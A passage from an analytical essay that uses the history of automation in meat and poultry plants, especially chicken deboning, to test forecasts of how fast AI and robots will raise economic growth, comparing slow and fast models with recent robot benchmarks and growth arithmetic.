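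One input to these results is weak. To measure how much work machines do, Jones and Tonetti asked ChatGPT's research tool to list the tasks in each industry and estimate how automated each one was in each decade. These estimates put American business at 33 per cent automated in 1950 and 81 per cent in 2023. If automation actually advanced at half that pace, the estimated lead of machines over people falls from 3.6 percentage points a year to 0.1. Few better measurements exist to check against. The meat industry is typical in this respect, with no public list of which plants use which machines.

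### Slow forecasts and fast ones

In *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) expect AI to transform the economy over decades, much as electricity did. They argue that inventing AI methods, developing products and adopting those products each have their own speed limit. In slides for a World Bank conference, Narayanan reported that about 40 per cent of American adults used generative AI, but for only 0.5 to 3.5 per cent of working hours. Narayanan also argued that AI has learned what it can from the internet and must now learn by doing, and that slow adoption therefore delays invention too.

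AI has improved greatly since then, and the slow view has changed its emphasis. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, expect capabilities to keep rising quickly. They still think human and organisational change will set the pace, but they treat the obstacles as something to study and remove. Their example is medicine, where clinical trials may hold back new drugs more than discovery does, and regulators could perhaps speed up trials.

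*GATE* (2025), from Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI, presents one of the faster forecasts. In its economic model, investment buys computing power, which is used to train larger AI models that can do more tasks. Copies of those models work as "digital workers" and raise output, some of which pays for more computing power. While automation is under way, growth in the model is 2 to 20 times the recent average of about 3 per cent a year.

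GATE also has weak links, but milder ones. Its default ρ is −0.65, which makes σ about 0.61. *AI and explosive growth redux* (Potlogea and Ho, 2025) reports that growth can pass 20 per cent a year when AI can do only 30 per cent of tasks. Under the formula, if digital workers do 30 per cent of tasks in unlimited quantity and everyone they displace moves to the other 70 per cent, the economy can do up to 2.5 times as much work. Over five years, that is growth of about 20 per cent a year, although output would lag behind unless investment in buildings and equipment kept up.

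Potlogea and Ho call their model's default forecast of 23 per cent growth in 2027 extremely unlikely. When they assumed that displaced workers could not change jobs, that investors were uncertain and that AI developers captured only part of the benefits, the model still forecast growth of 12 per cent a year with 40 per cent of tasks automated.

For meat plants, the important assumption in the GATE model is that software alone can replace a person at any task. Epoch AI acknowledges that AI would probably also need robots and other equipment. The model's technical paper, *GATE* (2025), does not distinguish manual from cognitive tasks. It calls this omission "particularly consequential" and attributes it partly to a lack of good measurements for robotics. Potlogea and Ho add that critics have faulted the model for leaving out diffusion. GATE can therefore show how much growth might follow if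 physical work were as easy to automate as office work, but not whether it is.

In *The industrial explosion*, Davidson and Hadshar (2025) expect physical work to speed up in stages. At first, AI tells human workers what to do, and physical output rises about tenfold within a few years. They attribute roughly a doubling to more productive workers, a tripling to better-run organisations and another doubling to more people doing manual work. Robots then run factories by themselves, and these factories could build copies of themselves about once a year. Davidson and Hadshar call this a rough research note and say they are less confident in its conclusions. AI Frontiers' *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* estimates a similar rate of copying from government data on what industries buy from one another, and argues that building the machinery AI would need is fairly straightforward.

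Economists seem to expect much less from robots. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* reports a survey that included a scenario for 2030 in which robots can do every task in autonomous factories. The economists gave it a 14 per cent chance on average. Assuming it happened, the median economist forecast growth of 3.5 per cent a year, only one percentage point above the forecast without that assumption.

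### What the forecasts mean for a deboning line

None of these forecasters discusses chicken, but their assumptions imply different futures for the workers on a cone line.

| Forecast | What limits the pace | The likely future of a deboning line |
|---|---|---|
| Narayanan and Kapoor | Products, people and organisations | A good robot goes on sale, and plants replace their crews over decades |
| GATE | Computing power | Once AI models are large enough, machines make the shoulder cut and plants use them almost at once |
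| Davidson and Hadshar | Human labour, then the supply of robots | AI guides the cutters within a few years, and robots later replace them |

The record best fits the timing of the slow forecast, since even the machines that worked well took decades to become common. It fits that forecast's explanation less well. Narayanan and Kapoor stress people and organisations, but the chicken companies that gave up boning machines did so because the machines wasted too much meat. The main obstacle was the machine, and better AI could remove that kind of obstacle.

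GATE has difficulty with the gap between AI being able to do a task and AI doing it. Camera grading of beef took 26 years to go from a promising prototype to official use, so a model that counts a task as automated once AI can do it would have been 26 years early.

The first stage of Davidson and Hadshar's industrial explosion looks unlikely on a cone line. When four cutters share a line running at 40 birds a minute, each makes ten cuts a minute all shift and already knows exactly what to do. The pace is limited by how fast they can move their hands, and a higher piece rate raises the risk of injury. AI could help a new worker waste less meat, but it could hardly double the speed of the cut. Better management could raise output only so much too. Tyson's plants were running at about 80 per cent of capacity in 2021, so running them all at full capacity would have raised output by about a quarter,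 far short of a tripling.

More manual workers could even delay the adoption of robots. If AI displaced office workers and some of them took jobs in meat plants, wages there would fall or rise more slowly. Boning machines would then be a worse purchase during Davidson and Hadshar's stage of AI-directed human labour, just when engineers were improving them.

### What robots can do now

AI has recently improved fastest at work done on a computer. The Remote Labor Index, which Mazeika and colleagues introduced in 2025, measures how often AI agents complete real freelance projects at least as well as a professional. The best agent did so on 2.5 per cent of projects in October 2025. In November 2026 Anthropic reported, in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, that Claude Fable 5.2 had reached 41.3 per cent.

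Robots are improving quickly as well. Google DeepMind announced in *Gemini Robotics 2.5* (2026) that a humanoid robot using its models had picked and packed car parts with 96 per cent success in a proof of concept on Mercedes-Benz production lines. Car parts are dry, rigid and nearly identical, so the task is closer to Tyson's robots boxing bags at Danville than to laying chops in trays. If each failure dropped a chop on the floor, a 4 per cent failure rate would also be too high. At $2 a chop, the waste would cost 8 cents for every chop packed, compared with about 2 cents to have a worker pack it.

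General-purpose language models can now control robots without special training. Artificial Analysis' *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026) describes a test in which a model steers a simulated humanoid through ten household and industrial tasks. The model practises each task just five times, keeps only the notes and code it wrote, and is then tested on it in ten new scenes with different rooms and lighting. The best model, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, succeeded in 61 of 100 attempts. A robot that could adapt to a new plant in days would remove much of the cost of fine-tuning.

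*The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating* (2026), the company Playground's analysis of its own index, found that robots' relative capabilities rose more than ninefold in the three months to November 2026, compared with 2.4-fold in the year before. Robots made no measurable progress on precision tasks in that earlier year, then improved sharply on them. Playground also found that robots are still slow and cannot yet do most of the tasks in physical tests.

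The same models have weaknesses that would matter in a boning room. Wallstreetcn, a Chinese financial news site, reported in October 2026 on RoboColiseum, a simulated contest in which four leading general models beat specialised robot software at following instructions and judging space. All four did worse than the best specialised program at tasks that involve handling objects, such as pouring or opening doors. Their scores also fell when the organisers added noise to the camera image or blocked part of the lens. Cameras in a boning room have to cope with cold, water and fat.

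Cost is another obstacle, though perhaps a short-lived one. In *Modern LLMs as robot control policies*, Toropov (2026) reports a test of GPT-6 Astra on a two-armed robot, done for Toloka, a company that sells data for training AI. The model picked out the right object 90 per cent of the time, against 30 per cent for conventional control software, but each attempt cost about $5 and Toropov had to adjust the system for the model's delays. A worker who costs $79,000 a year and makes ten shoulder cuts a minute costs about 6 cents a cut, roughly one-eightieth as much. If the price of running the model fell tenfold a year, it would match the worker's cost in about two years.

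A plant might never need to run a large model for each cut. Georgia Tech's robot corrects its knife with a network small enough to train on one consumer graphics card. A large model could write the code for such a network or design the simulator used to train it, and the plant would pay for that work only once.

These tests show that robots can now see, plan and adapt far better than the machines meat plants own. But none of the tests involved cutting along a hidden bone or measured yield, so it is still unknown whether robots can bone a chicken breast as well as a skilled crew.

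### Does the meat record apply elsewhere?

Much other work resembles meat processing in ways that slow automation. Nurses, electricians and mechanics handle physical things that differ each time. Many work in buildings designed for people, and the owner of an old plant has less reason to automate than the builder of a new one. Small errors can also be expensive, and a robot that wired one house in a hundred incorrectly would be unacceptable.

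In some respects meat plants are an easy case for automation, because workers repeat the same task on a line, at rates such as ten times a minute, and the result can be weighed. That isn't true of the tasks Jones and Tonetti suggest people may go on doing for decades, such as rewiring a renovated building or helping an elderly patient with dementia through a confused night. Engineers had better conditions in meat plants than they would in most houses and hospitals, yet workers still cut most American chicken breasts off the bone by hand. But wet meat on a hidden skeleton is harder to handle than most things in a warehouse or a car factory.

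Evidence from other factories also points to slow gains. *The Rise of Industrial AI in America* (McElheran, Yang and colleagues, 2025) used Census Bureau surveys of tens of thousands of American manufacturers and found that those using more AI were less productive at first. They bought more robots, cut jobs and built up stocks of half-finished goods, which suggests the new technology had disrupted the flow of work. Manufacturers that had adopted AI by 2017 and survived later grew faster in sales, employment and output per worker up to 2021.

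The size of the early loss is uncertain. Plants that scored one standard deviation higher for AI use had productivity 1.33 percentage points lower. When McElheran and colleagues tried to separate the effect of AI from the characteristics of plants that choose to use it, the loss grew to about 60 points, which is hard to believe as an average for ordinary plants. Their method relies on whether plants reported a shortage of AI skills, and plants with that shortage may be badly run in other ways. The surveys also predate today's AI models. The finding that older plants lost more is easier to accept, because meat companies have had trouble fitting new machines into old buildings. About a third of the older plants' loss came from giving up good management habits, such as tracking production targets.

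Some of this disruption would be harder for a meat plant to handle than for other factories. A factory that makes metal parts can let them pile up between machines while its engineers solve a problem, but a poultry plant can't do this for long because raw chicken spoils.

The meat record is much weaker evidence about digital work, and its lags of 20 to 30 years for steel machinery are a poor guide to how fast software will spread. A company that wants AI to draft contracts or write code does not have to move walls and drains, and it can cancel the subscription if the results are poor. Tyson's reasons for delay (stopping a line, recovering the price of a machine, filling it with enough birds) mostly don't apply. Organisations still have to change how they work, though, and the small share of working hours in Narayanan's figures shows that people can try AI without relying on it.

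AI may also shorten the development of robots. Georgia Tech has been publishing work on deboning for 27 years without a product to sell. If AI had cut that research time by nine-tenths, and the finished robot then took as long as gutting machines did to come into common use, the whole process would take 23 to 33 years instead of 47 to 57. AI engineers could shorten the second stage too, because some of the time gutting machines took was spent improving them, and plants buy a good machine sooner than a mediocre one. They could do less to shorten trials in working plants, or disputes like the one over where to set the lines between beef grades.

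The number of robots needed would probably not limit the automation of this job. A robot that takes six seconds a bird and runs two eight-hour shifts, 260 days a year, can cut the shoulders of about 2.5 million chickens a year. Even if plants boned every American chicken, they would need fewer than 4,000 such robots, so they would not have to wait for robot factories that can copy themselves.

A more serious objection to using the meat record is that most of the machines in it could not learn. Each new job needed a new machine, which had to be designed, sold and installed. Once a plant owns robots that can learn, a new task may need only a software update. The first robots might spread as slowly as Scott's lamb cutter did, but later tasks might follow within months. The meat record cannot test this, because no plant has yet owned such robots long enough. Tasks that need heavy cutting equipment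 would still limit the gain, because new software alone would not let a packing robot do them.

### Capability, adoption and growth

People who cite slow automation as a reason to expect a slow AI transition may mean that AI's abilities will improve slowly, that businesses will adopt AI slowly, or that the economy will grow slowly. The record from meat and poultry plants does not support these claims equally.

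The record of automation in meat plants is weak evidence that AI's abilities will improve slowly. Most of the machines repeated set motions or measured only the outside of the animal, so their limits are a poor guide to systems that learn. The Remote Labor Index and the recent robot tests are more direct evidence, and they show rapid improvement. The meat plants do give a reason to measure whether a robot would be profitable in production, as well as how often it succeeds. A robot that succeeds on 96 per cent of attempts may be impressive in a demonstration and still lose money on a line where 1 per cent of the meat is worth more than a crew's wages.

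The record is much better evidence on adoption, at least where a business has to install heavy equipment in a building already in use. Good gutting machines took decades to spread, even among companies that wanted and could afford them. These delays could shrink if robots become cheap to rent and easy to move, but they are unlikely to disappear.

Slow adoption of robots does not by itself imply slow growth. Suppose AI takes over all cognitive work within ten years and physical work stays as manual as it is now. By Jones and Tonetti's rough figures, cognitive workers, manual workers and capital each receive a third of output. The table shows the effect if displaced workers leave the workforce, and the effect if they all move into manual work and do it as well as the people already there.

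| | σ = 0.3 | σ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Total gain, displaced workers leave | 19% | 50% |
| Extra growth a year for ten years | 1.8 points | 4.1 points |
| Total gain, displaced workers move to manual jobs | 48% | 100% |
| Extra growth a year for ten years | 4.0 points | 7.2 points |

Added to normal growth of about 3 per cent, these gains would give the United States a decade of growth at 5 to 10 per cent a year, even if no plant added a robot to its cone line. The calculation leaves out faster research, which could raise growth further, and the time businesses need to reorganise, which would lower it. The extra growth would end after the ten years unless AI had also begun to speed up the remaining work.

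An economic takeoff, meaning sustained growth of 20 per cent or more, therefore also depends on machines taking over physical work quickly. The evidence from meat and poultry plants counts most against forecasts that assume this will happen quickly. GATE, for example, assumes that software can do any job, and AI Frontiers describes the necessary machinery as easy to build. The plants are much weaker evidence against a decade of unusually fast growth from AI that does office work.
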